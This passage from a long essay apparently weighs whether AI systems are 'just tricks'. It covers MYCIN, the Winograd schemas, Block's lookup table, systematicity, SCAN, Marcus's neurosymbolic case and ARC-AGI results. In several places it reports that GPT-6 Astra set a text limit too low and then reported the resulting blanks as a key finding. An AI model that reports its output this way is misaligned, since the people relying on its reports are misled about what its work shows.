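The first-step fallacy is a real fallacy, but pointing it out only removes an argument for optimism and doesn't show that the goal is far away. Dreyfus's evidence for that has held up unevenly. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching some 200 million positions a second. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) made fun of another of Dreyfus's arguments, that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. On the other hand, Dreyfus approvingly quoted Claude Shannon's idea of a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which fairly describes a neural network, except that today's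 networks run on digital chips. His complaint about programs that follow explicit rules has held up much better than his conclusion about digital computers.

### Borrowed names and missing common sense

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, thought his colleagues were misleading themselves by the way they named things. His 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" gives the example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". In the passage quoted in levon003's *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott says this begs the question, and that the researcher should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it understands anything.

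Another of McDermott's examples was a diagram in which an "is a" link joins the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. As Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* points out, the HAPPINESS node contains only its name. McDermott suggested renaming STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, so that the link then reads "HAPPINESS is a G1073". The program runs as before, so whatever the English words seemed to add came from the reader. In a closing remark that Stafforini quotes in *Drew McDermott*, he said he was confident that other fields had faults as bad as AI's.

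McDermott's complaint about "wishful mnemonics" does not apply to the units of a trained neural network, since nobody labels them "happiness". But people still name the methods and the tests, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has revived the complaint for present-day AI. If a model gets a high score on a test called "reading comprehension", we know that it does well on that test, but we need a further argument to conclude that it comprehends what it reads.

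In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984) called expert systems brittle because people find them hard to extend beyond their original scope and the programs usually don't recognise their own limitations. His example was MYCIN, an expert system for blood infections. On the cases it was designed for, MYCIN did better than medical students and practising doctors and about as well as specialists. But it could hold information only about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, and had no way to represent illness or death. It asked many questions about a patient but never compared one patient with another, so it would have been difficult to modify it to learn from experience.

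If a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, its rules lead it to recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. The rules correctly select a drug that kills the organism, but the doctor needs to know how to keep the patient alive. MYCIN cannot distinguish between these problems because it cannot represent death. Its makers could add a rule for cholera, but that would not cover any other case they had not thought of.

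McCarthy did not conclude that AI needed a new paradigm. He had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958, and he wanted to build them in the symbolic tradition, by expressing everyday knowledge in formal terms. He also thought MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense, since a doctor would know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too. One can therefore fully accept the charge of brittleness and still reject step 3 of the argument.

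### Cheap tricks and the Winograd schemas

The phrase "cheap tricks" comes from Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. In "On Our Best Behaviour", a lecture he gave on receiving a research prize in 2013, he asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Most people have never considered this, but they can work out that it couldn't, because its legs are too short to clear the hedges. A program could also answer "no" by searching a large collection of text for crocodiles in steeplechases and finding none, but the same trick would give the wrong answer for a gazelle.

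In 2010, Levesque proposed a test designed so that programs could not pass it with such tricks. He called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis. The best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program must say what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A tester picks one version of each pair at random, so a program that always chooses the nearer noun will be right half the time on average. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is too easy, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

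Programs beat the test in less than a decade. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that no program did much better than chance at a contest in 2016. In May 2019 Kocijan reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 questions with a language model, and in November another group reached 90.1%. People hired online had scored 92.1% on about half of the same set. Both programs were transformers trained on enormous amounts of text and then on similar questions.

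Gary Marcus and several of the people who had built the test helped write this account of its defeat, and they did not conclude that the programs had common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them by email in 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding, and they decided he had been right. They thought their mistake had been to assume that because people use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, a machine must do so too. The score of an earlier program that reasoned with explicit rules was also misleading. It solved 84.2% of the schemas when people translated the sentences into its notation and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software did the translating.

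The 2022 verdict depended partly on what language models couldn't yet do. Kocijan and colleagues suggested two better tests: answering free-form questions about a long document, or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Both are now ordinary uses of an LLM. But they are still right that a task can require common sense of people without requiring it of every machine that does it.

### Block's lookup table

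The philosopher Ned Block took this point to its limit with a detailed version of the look-up table argument that Maudlin used. In 1981 Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defended the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, he thought, and still differ in intelligence. His target was an improved version of Turing's test, which defines intelligence in conversation as the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to any series of typed inputs. The argument goes roughly as follows:

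1. A judge can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. Programmers could in principle choose a sensible reply for every point in every one of these conversations, perhaps by imagining what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say, and store them all in a table.
3. A machine that looked up the conversation so far and printed the stored reply would have the capacity to converse sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge typed.
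4. This machine would have no more intelligence than a toaster. The intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.
5. Therefore the capacity to converse sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

Pruss (2024) gives a version that needs no programmers. Suppose there is a fact about how a woman named Alice would answer each possible series of questions. Then a machine containing a list of those answers is possible, even if nobody could ever discover them.

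Suppose the judge types only 100 words in the hour, from a vocabulary of 1,000. The table would then need a separate entry for each of 1,000^100 = 10^300 possible series of inputs. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even with one atom per entry, the table would use them all up by the judge's 27th word, since 1,000^27 is 10^81. Most of these series are gibberish, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, 100 words would still require 10^100 entries.

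The computer scientist Stuart Shieber says that the possibility of memorised answers is the best argument against a behavioural test (*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, 2015). He replies in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that the laws of nature rule out a machine that passes the test this way, and he uses the age of the universe to estimate how long a test such a machine could pass. If he is right, nothing that passes a reasonably long test has done so by memorising every conversation. Pruss grants that a table of all those conversations would not fit in the universe, but says that this is not the point.

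Block and Shieber can both be right, because they answer different questions. Block asked what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Shieber's argument is about what we can infer from a good conversation. Such a conversation can be strong evidence of intelligence despite the counterexample, just as a footprint is excellent evidence of a foot even though a freak wind could conceivably carve one. A follower of Turing could also deny premise 4 by arguing that nobody has reliable intuitions about an object larger than the universe.

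An LLM cannot be storing every reply, so it must be exploiting regularities in language and in what people talk about. But this doesn't settle whether it is more than a collection of tricks. MYCIN wasn't a lookup table either, and the cholera patient would still have died under the treatment it recommended.

### The charge against LLMs

Emily Bender and colleagues gave the charge its most famous name in their 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which is mostly about the costs and biases of ever larger language models. They described such a model as stitching together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. They were writing before ChatGPT and before reinforcement learning on checkable problems. A model rewarded for reaching the correct answer, however it gets there, is no longer just imitating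 text that people wrote. That makes "parrot" a poor description of the training, but it doesn't answer their objection about meaning, because the program that checks the answer only compares symbols.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, describes an LLM in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* as a database that contains programs as well as facts. In his view, the network has picked up millions of small text-processing programs by learning to predict text from the web, and a prompt works like an address for finding them. The prompt "How do you sort a list in Python? Answer like a pirate" retrieves knowledge about sorting and then a program that changes the style of a text. He gives the example that for a few months after ChatGPT's release, when users asked whether 10 kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers was heavier, it answered that they weighed the same. The web contains many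 copies of a trick question that compares one kilo of each, and ChatGPT gave the answer to that question. Chollet says that companies then fixed such failures one prompt at a time, and that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and suggesting better answers.

Chollet ties intelligence to the ability to handle novelty and infers that an LLM is "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. That prediction has not held, since GPT-6 Astra, in a harness that kept its reasoning, needed fewer actions than the median human tester on nearly all levels of ARC Prize's unfamiliar puzzle games. One could defend his view by saying that Astra retrieved very general programs, such as one for guessing the rules and testing the guess. But then the store includes programs for dealing with novelty, and calling it a store no longer implies the limitation Chollet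 had in mind. Stored programs can also be combined, as two are in his pirate example, and all software consists of combinations of a processor's limited set of basic instructions.

Mitchell makes the case against more recent models in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). She grants that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing research problems, but her argument is about how well one ability predicts another. In people, one skill is a good guide to related skills, so we expect someone who can do advanced mathematics to manage a primary-school problem. Mitchell reports an experiment in which researchers at Apple tested this in models by adding irrelevant details to arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller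 than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, whatever the size of those five. All the models tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

Her clearest example of a trick is an older one, a 2018 network that classified photographs of skin lesions. It was very accurate, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers were more common in the training photographs of malignant lesions. This trick also works on test photographs from the same source, so the accuracy score cannot reveal it.

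Neither experiment shows how the models of late 2026 behave, which would take new measurements. But Mitchell's version of the charge has an advantage over Block's, because evidence can count for or against it. In Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, she says that the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". By her standard, Astra's success with unfamiliar games is some evidence of understanding, and its failures at office work are evidence that it is unreliable.

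### Human minds as improvised parts

One reply is that the human mind may be a collection of tricks too. Marvin Minsky argued for this in *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he described the mind as many small processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder switches on others called Begin, Add and End, and Add uses Find, Get and Put. The simplest agents work without any information about towers. Minsky thought that intelligence comes from the great variety of such parts and not from any single principle.

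Gary Marcus's *Kluge* (2008) argues that evolution built the human mind out of kluges, clumsy solutions that work surprisingly well, by adding new parts to whatever was already there. Memory is one of his main examples. A computer stores each item at a known address and can go straight to it, but people have to rely on cues and context. This is why someone can forget where the car is today while remembering where it was yesterday.

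If Minsky and Marcus are right about people, step 2 of the argument fails as it stands. The fact that a program consists of improvised parts doesn't show that it lacks intelligence, since by the same reasoning people would lack it too.

Sceptics can answer that even if every mind is a kluge, most kluges, such as a car engine held together with tape, are not minds. They care about what the parts can do together. People forget where they parked, but they notice that they have forgotten and go and look. A person who has learned that large things don't fit into small containers can use this to pack a suitcase, follow a story or cut an article to length. Marcus can therefore consistently hold that people are kluges and that LLMs lack something people have. This answer seems logically sound to me, but it changes the objection from what LLMs are made of to what their parts can do together.

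The complaint is now about abilities the whole program lacks rather than what it consists of. Sceptics have to test the whole program to establish that it lacks them.

### The AI effect

Defenders of AI also complain that once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. They call this the AI effect. If people take every success as evidence that the task was easy, no success can be evidence that the machine is intelligent. People usually credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Dreyfus reasoned this way in a footnote, where he wrote that programs that imitated investment bankers "merely show" that some human activities are simple and stereotyped enough to formalise.

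Sceptics have a reasonable answer in some cases. We often don't know what a task requires until something does it, and finding out that a machine can play chess well by counting out moves is a discovery about chess. As Kocijan and colleagues point out, most people don't excel at chess and are no less intelligent for it. Hofstadter also made the objection to the Winograd test in his email eight years before machines passed it. At a conference in 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the test's designers whether success on it alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. That is a good question for anyone who proposes a test, because an answer given in advance is hard to change later.

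Dreyfus did commit himself in advance. In a table of intelligent activities, he entered "None" for the kinds of program that could perform one group, which included guessing riddles, translating a natural language by understanding words in context, and recognising varied and distorted patterns. Programs on digital computers now do all of these, so he was wrong about this group. A defender of Dreyfus could say that the programs do so without understanding, but his table was about which activities a digital computer could carry out.

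### Consisting of tricks and being nothing more

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. The first is that a program consists of tricks, meaning that each part is a limited procedure that works in some cases and fails in others. The second is that the program is nothing more than tricks, meaning that its parts together can't handle a case that none of them was suited to. Minsky accepted the first claim about people but would have rejected the second.

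MYCIN is a clear case of the second. Its rules were good, but nothing in the program could check their output against the purpose of treating a patient. GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. In Epoch AI's experiment, it set a text limit too low and then reported the resulting blanks as a key finding. This mistake was much like MYCIN's, because the model completed the procedure without regard to its purpose. Yet in the puzzle games it worked out rules that nobody had given it and changed its plans to suit them, which MYCIN could not have done.

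A list of the tricks in a program, however long, supports only the first claim. To support the second, a sceptic has to test how well the parts work together on something new. Researchers can do this by changing tasks in ways the training did not cover, or by examining what a trained network computes as it produces an answer.

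## The view that symbols and rules are missing

Some critics think they can predict which new combinations a neural network will fail on. They think networks lack symbols that keep their meaning wherever they occur and rules that apply to every symbol of the right type, both of which symbolic AI had from the start. If they are right, the next paradigm will be neurosymbolic, meaning it will combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs.

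### The systematicity argument

In 1988, when backpropagation had just brought networks back into fashion, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that networks could not be the whole story about the mind. They started from a fact about speakers. Nobody meets a native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl but can't say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised an enormous phrase book could easily be in that position, since one can learn any line of a phrase book without the others. Such a person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and have no idea how to put Uncle Arthur's cat on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the property that real speakers have systematicity, and they attributed it to thought as well as to language. Their argument goes like this:

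1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part means the same in both.
3. A neural network either has representations with parts of this kind, and processes them according to their arrangement, or it doesn't.
4. If it doesn't, it cannot explain why thought is systematic.
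5. If it does, it is a symbol system that happens to run on a network, and connectionism is no alternative to the symbolic account of the mind.
6. So connectionism is either wrong about thought or not a rival theory of it.

Premise 1 is hard to deny for simple sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended it to animals. They thought that an animal able to learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square, but they admitted that this was a bet. They also acknowledged that nobody knows exactly how systematic languages are. For example, knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help someone understand the idiom "kicked the bucket" when they first hear it.

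They supported premise 2 by pointing to inferences. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference works only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time, and a vague similarity between relations wouldn't guarantee it. But the learner's experience could also explain systematicity. Children hear the same names before and after the same verbs thousands of times, and a learner without built-in symbols might pick up the pattern from that.

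Premise 4 seems to count against symbol systems too. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined a network with one unit for "P and Q and R" and an unrelated unit for "P and Q". A network that can infer P from the first need not be able to infer it from the second. It could even draw the inference only from premises it had acquired on Tuesdays. But a programmer could write a symbolic program with the same restriction. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa concluded that neither theory explains systematicity by itself. The symbolic theory must also assume that the rules are general, and the network theory must assume that the training was suitable.

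Premise 5 matters much more to a psychologist than to an engineer. If a trained network implemented a symbol system, connectionists would have lost an argument about the mind, but the engineer would have a machine that reasons systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument shows that AI is missing a paradigm only with the further premise that training won't produce such a network. They did not try to prove that premise, and they agreed that networks can in principle implement symbol systems.

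### Binding a role to a filler

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, tried to avoid both halves of the dilemma. He agreed that networks needed the power of symbols, but he thought a network that merely implemented a symbolic program would be "just as brittle" as the original, though perhaps faster and less sensitive to faulty hardware. He wanted representations with symbolic structure that a network could process by weighing many pieces of evidence at once.

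The difficulty is to record who does what. Suppose a network represents John by the numbers (2, 1) and Mary by (1, 3). If it represents "John loves Mary" by adding them, it gets (3, 4), and it gets (3, 4) for "Mary loves John" as well. Smolensky's solution was to give the roles numbers too, and to bind each filler to its role by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. Let the lover's role be (1, 1) and the loved one's role be (1, −1). Then:

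- John as lover is (2×1, 2×1, 1×1, 1×1) = (2, 2, 1, 1).
- Mary as loved is (1×1, 1×−1, 3×1, 3×−1) = (1, −1, 3, −3).
- "John loves Mary" is their sum, (3, 1, 4, −2).

The same procedure gives (3, −1, 4, 2) for "Mary loves John", so the two thoughts now differ. The network can also recover the parts. To find the lover in the first sentence, it multiplies each pair of numbers by the lover's role and adds the products, which gives 3×1 + 1×1 = 4 and 4×1 − 2×1 = 2. The lover's role multiplied by itself in this way gives 2, so the network halves both results to get (2, 1), which is John. Mary's contribution cancels out because the two roles multiplied together give 1×1 + 1×−1 = 0. The same steps with the loved one's role give (1, 3), which is Mary.

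With only two numbers per role, a third role would have to overlap with the others, and the answers would then contain traces of the wrong filler. Smolensky saw the gradual decline in performance in such cases as an advantage. The representations also grow quickly. If each filler takes 1,000 numbers and each role takes 10, binding one filler to one role takes 10,000, and putting "John loves Mary" inside "Bill thinks that John loves Mary" multiplies the size by ten again.

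Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that the word "John" is physically present in a written sentence and can have effects, whereas the parts of Smolensky's sum are not really there. The example supports them in one sense, because John's pair (2, 1) appears nowhere in (3, 1, 4, −2). But the network can recover John exactly and act on the result, which is enough for engineering purposes. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that several researchers had built networks with structured representations, so the real disagreement had to be about something else.

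Smolensky designed this scheme by hand, which is a more damaging limitation for AI. He thought the learning methods of 1990 were too weak for a network to discover such representations of language by itself. A network that can represent a structured thought may never learn to do so, and only experiments could show what training produces.

### Tests on new combinations

The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the computational linguist Marco Baroni ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2018. They used an artificial language called SCAN, in which 13 English words form about 21,000 commands. A network reads a command and must write out the actions. For "walk twice" it should write WALK WALK, and for "jump around right" a right turn followed by a jump, repeated four times.

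Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks from scratch. A network trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right. They then removed every command containing "jump" from the training set, except the word by itself, and tested the network on combinations such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right, although it was trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice". When they trained on short action sequences and tested on longer ones, the best score was 20.8%. These networks look just like the phrase-book learner that Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

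The networks failed when "jump" was the held-out command, but the best one got 90.3% right when it was "turn left" instead. The training commands still included ones like "walk left", whose answers contain the left-turn action, so the network had been trained on that action in combinations. It had no such training with "jump", and nothing in the data indicated that the word belonged with "walk" and "run", which people would assume from knowing English.

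LLMs soon did very well on SCAN. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that showed how to split a long command into shorter ones and translate them in turn. Without any change to its weights, the model scored at least 99% on every version of the test, including the one with longer sequences. With examples that reasoned step by step but didn't split up the command, it scored only 16%. So the model could do the task but needed to be shown how to break it up. Its training data also included a large part of the internet, where "jump" is used much like "walk", so its success is weak evidence about learning from scratch.

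Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Nature* in 2023. They first tested 25 people on an invented language in which, for example, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean that the previous symbol should appear three times. After 14 examples, people answered 80.7% of the new instructions correctly. Lake and Baroni then trained a small standard transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, on many such languages. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network had to learn to combine the meanings given in the examples instead of memorising them. It scored 82.4%. The two scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni also included typical human mistakes in the training.

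On SCAN, a network trained in the same way made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands. It was a transformer with no added symbols and no change to its basic design. This is strong evidence against the claim that networks cannot learn to be systematic. A follower of Fodor could say that the network had learned to implement a symbol system, and that symbolic programs had generated all the training languages. The network also got every longer SCAN sequence wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn had distinguished systematicity from productivity, the ability to handle thoughts of unlimited length, and this training method produced only systematicity.

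Large models could also fail when asked for a fact in reverse. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. They called this the reversal curse. The model could understand both questions, and models had no such trouble when the fact was in the prompt, but it lacked a way to retrieve a stored fact starting from either name. Human memory has a milder version of this fault. For example, people find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

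A harder test of combination is ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that ARC Prize introduced in 2025. Each puzzle shows two to six grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to another grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, and most rules combine two or more simpler ones. In the 2025 contest, which limits computing power and keeps its puzzles private, the winning score was 24.03%, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%. Within a year, then, teams had overcome most of what stopped earlier programs from combining rules, and how they did so bears on whether symbols were the missing ingredient.

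### Marcus's programme

Gary Marcus has argued for symbols and rules longer and more publicly than anyone else. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he claimed that the mind uses variables, as algebra does. Someone who understands y = x can copy anything, however unfamiliar. One of his examples was a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples, such as 1010 and 0100. Given the odd number 1111, a person answers 1111, whereas the network typically answers 1110.

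Training changes each weight in proportion to its input. The last digit of an even binary number is always 0, so the weights from that input never change, and the network learns only that the last output should be 0. A defender can reply that this rule fits the training examples. People assume that what holds for the other digits holds for the last, and an engineer can build the same assumption into a network by using one set of weights at every position, as a transformer does with words. Marcus can answer that an operation that applies to any input is what he means by a variable. If so, he disagrees with the engineer much less than it first appears.

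In a 2018 essay, "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", Marcus listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, including its need for huge amounts of data and its lack of a natural way to handle hierarchical structure. He wanted researchers to keep deep learning but treat it as one tool among several. His opponents LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton had also called for new paradigms, in *Nature* in 2015, but they wanted to replace the manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors, which are lists of numbers.

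Marcus's 2022 essay in Nautilus cited as evidence a contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, in which a purely symbolic program had just beaten the best deep-learning entries by about three to one. He suspected that this was because the game builds a new dungeon each time, so a player must reason about objects and their relations and can't rely on similar past positions. But the best LLMs now usually win Slay the Spire, which also varies from game to game, and this counts against his explanation as a general claim about networks.

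He also gave four reasons for preferring hybrids, and some have held up better than others. He thought it foolish to build AI without the knowledge that people have written down in symbols, but LLMs absorbed much of that knowledge by predicting text. He said that networks struggled with arithmetic, and companies largely worked around this by letting models run calculators and programs, which supports him. He said that symbols make results easier to verify, and this reason has held up best, since mathematicians now rely on symbolic checkers to confirm proofs that LLMs write. His last reason was that nobody can see why a network decides as it does, but a hybrid solves this problem only for its symbolic part.

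### The dispute over Claude Code

In April 2026 Marcus claimed vindication in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, writing that "The paradigm has changed." The advance was Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which an LLM writes, runs and corrects software. Marcus argued that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, and that scaling was no longer the essence of innovation. He pointed to a 3,167-line section of its leaked source code, which he described as largely one big if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He said that McCarthy, Minsky and Simon would have recognised it instantly.

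The number of branches shows only that Claude Code contains a lot of ordinary software. Web browsers also contain thousands of if-then branches, and nobody calls them symbolic AI. The branches would support Marcus's claim only if they did some of the reasoning, rather than just handling files, permissions and errors. A reader who congratulated Marcus also pointed out that similar code had surrounded language models almost from the start, since GPT-3's makers used simple string matching to check its output for forbidden content. If such code is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the new paradigm is as old as GPT-3 and already existed when Marcus was saying that the field needed it.

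A better case for Marcus is that an LLM can run the code it writes. An LLM asked to add up 10,000 numbers will probably make a mistake, but it can write a three-line program and have an interpreter, the software that runs the program, compute the sum exactly. Marcus says that symbolic AI does an important part of the work in such cases. He is right, though it isn't obvious how much credit the symbolic part deserves. An online commenter in *LLM + interpreter is considered neurosymbolic rather than just ‘scale.’* replied that one might as well deny that evolution produced intelligent software engineers, because engineers are also much worse at their jobs without a Python interpreter.

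In the expert system MYCIN, people wrote the rules and the program only applied them. In AlphaGo, which Marcus's *Nautilus* essay counts among the hybrids, people wrote the search procedure and networks guided it. In a present-day coding agent, the network determines when to write a program, writes it for the case at hand, uses the output and often discards the program. Symbols are still necessary, but the network has taken over the task of finding the right rules, at which the makers of expert systems failed.

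One entry in the ARC-AGI-2 contest works this way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an LLM each write programs that might transform the grids correctly, and test them in separate workspaces. Another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, without internet access and on four modest graphics chips. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) had argued that deep learning was not enough and that a solution would also need program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. Knoop and Chollet were right about the method, at least for this entry, but they had presented program synthesis as something to add to deep learning, and here a neural network does the synthesis.

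Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own. Measuring how much the symbolic part contributed would require running the same model on the same puzzles with and without the ability to execute programs. OpenAI's comparison of two harnesses for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't measure this, because the better harness helped by preserving the model's own reasoning and supplied no rules about the games.

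Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, saw further vindication in September, when Astra described unfamiliar games in a compact symbolic notation of its own. He said the key question was how robust this ability is. His argument had changed since 2001, when he expected networks without built-in symbols to fail to generalise. He now counted a network's use of symbols as support for his view. Both positions can be reasonable, since he always said that intelligence requires symbols. But if a trained network can produce its own symbols, a new paradigm isn't needed to supply them.

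### AlexNot, a system without a neural network

A program with no neural network shows more clearly what symbols can do by themselves. Case and Danger built one called AlexNot "to discover what deep learning is missing", and describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). AlexNot tries to solve the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles by searching for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid.

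AlexNot favours programs that compress the examples, which penalises both errors and memorised answers. Suppose a puzzle has three finished grids of 100 cells each, in ten colours. Listing all 300 cells takes about 1,000 bits, because choosing among ten colours takes 3.3 bits per cell. If "reflect the grid" is one of 64 basic operations, naming it takes only 6 bits, and no corrections are needed if it reproduces every cell. "Leave the grid alone" also takes 6 bits, but if it gets 40 cells wrong, correcting them takes roughly another 460. The reflection is therefore the shortest description and, unlike the list of cells, can also be applied to the new grid.

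There are far too many possible programs to try them all, so AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies promising candidates and keeps the best. Pattern-matchers based on ideas such as movement, counting and sameness guide the search, as intuition would for a person. A person can read every step of the resulting solution.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The third-place system in the 2025 contest scored 12.64% on a different, private set of puzzles and cost thousands of times more to run. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with that year's winner, NVARC, which they describe as purely neural. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, while NVARC alone had won with 24.03% on the private set. If the leaderboard and private puzzles are about equally difficult, adding AlexNot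 raised the score by about 7.5 points.

That is close to the most one could expect. If two solvers scored 24.03% and 13.33%, and one's success on a puzzle were unrelated to the other's, at least one of them would solve about 34% of the puzzles. So AlexNot evidently solves many puzzles that NVARC does not. Case and Danger take the gain as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than apart. But a second neural network whose weaknesses differed from NVARC's as much as AlexNot's do might have added as much, so a fair test would compare the two pairings.

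The low cost is the most impressive part of the result, and it is evidence against the view that a program needs billions of weights to handle an unfamiliar puzzle. A variant of AlexNot also recovered known differential equations from a few noisy measurements, so the method works on more than coloured grids. But people chose the basic ideas it works with, much as they supplied the rules of expert systems. The two authors also don't want AI to go back to symbols alone. AlexNot runs without a neural network, but they used Anthropic's Claude models, which are neural networks, to help with the code and research.

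### Whether the hybrid has already arrived

The answer depends on the definition of "neurosymbolic". If a network with ordinary code around it qualifies, the first networks put to practical use were already hybrids, and the term doesn't identify a change of paradigm. A stricter definition would require the symbolic part to do some of the problem-solving, such as searching, calculating or checking. AlphaGo met that definition in 2016, and the leading coding agents of 2026 meet it whenever they run a program to get an answer.

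Coding agents come fairly close to passing the test for a new paradigm based on Kuhn's exemplars. They solve problems that earlier models kept failing to solve, laboratories everywhere copy the design, and researchers increasingly judge models by what they accomplish with tools. But we lack evidence that larger networks without interpreters would have gone on failing. The central network is also still a transformer, trained mostly by prediction and reward. The coding agent is therefore an improvement within an existing tradition, by the same standard as the transformer was.

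Some proponents also want the network's own operations to apply to variables by design, so that any network able to understand "John loves Mary" must also be able to understand "Mary loves John". Smolensky's multiplication was an attempt at this, but no leading LLM in 2026 is designed that way. Lake and Baroni's transformer suggests that training can produce much of the same behaviour without guaranteeing it. Whether a guarantee is worth having depends on the use. A bank would want one for its accounts, and can get it by having the model call an ordinary program.

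Marcus never regarded the hybrid as sufficient. He calls it the starting point of a longer programme that also needs explicit knowledge, better reasoning and models of the world, and he still describes Claude Code as far from perfect. But he also said in April that the paradigm had changed, which makes it harder to argue that the shift is far off. Unless he was wrong, the coding agent is the change he asked for in 2001, and it took about a quarter of a century to arrive.

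The remaining failures don't seem to come from a shortage of symbols. When GPT-6 Astra reported its blank answers as a finding, the software had followed its instructions exactly. The model could have written a rule to count the blanks and raise an alarm, but it failed to identify the need for one. A person who made that mistake once would probably remember it the next time, which is why other critics think the problem is how machines learn.

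## The view that the way machines learn is wrong

When GPT-6 Astra reported its own blank answers as a finding, the mistake changed nothing in the model. Companies stop changing an LLM's weights before they release it, so the next copy starts with the same weights. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and François Chollet all think that LLMs learn in the wrong way and that larger models will have the same fault, but they disagree about the remedy. LeCun wants machines to learn by predicting what happens in the physical world, Sutton wants them to learn from the results of their own actions, and Chollet wants them to write a new program for each new task from a handful of examples.

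### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

In 2023 LeCun argued that a model which writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) is bound to go wrong in long answers. Written out, the argument is:

1. At each token there is a probability e that the model makes an error that spoils the answer.
2. These errors are independent of one another.
3. No later token can repair an error.
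4. So an answer of n tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

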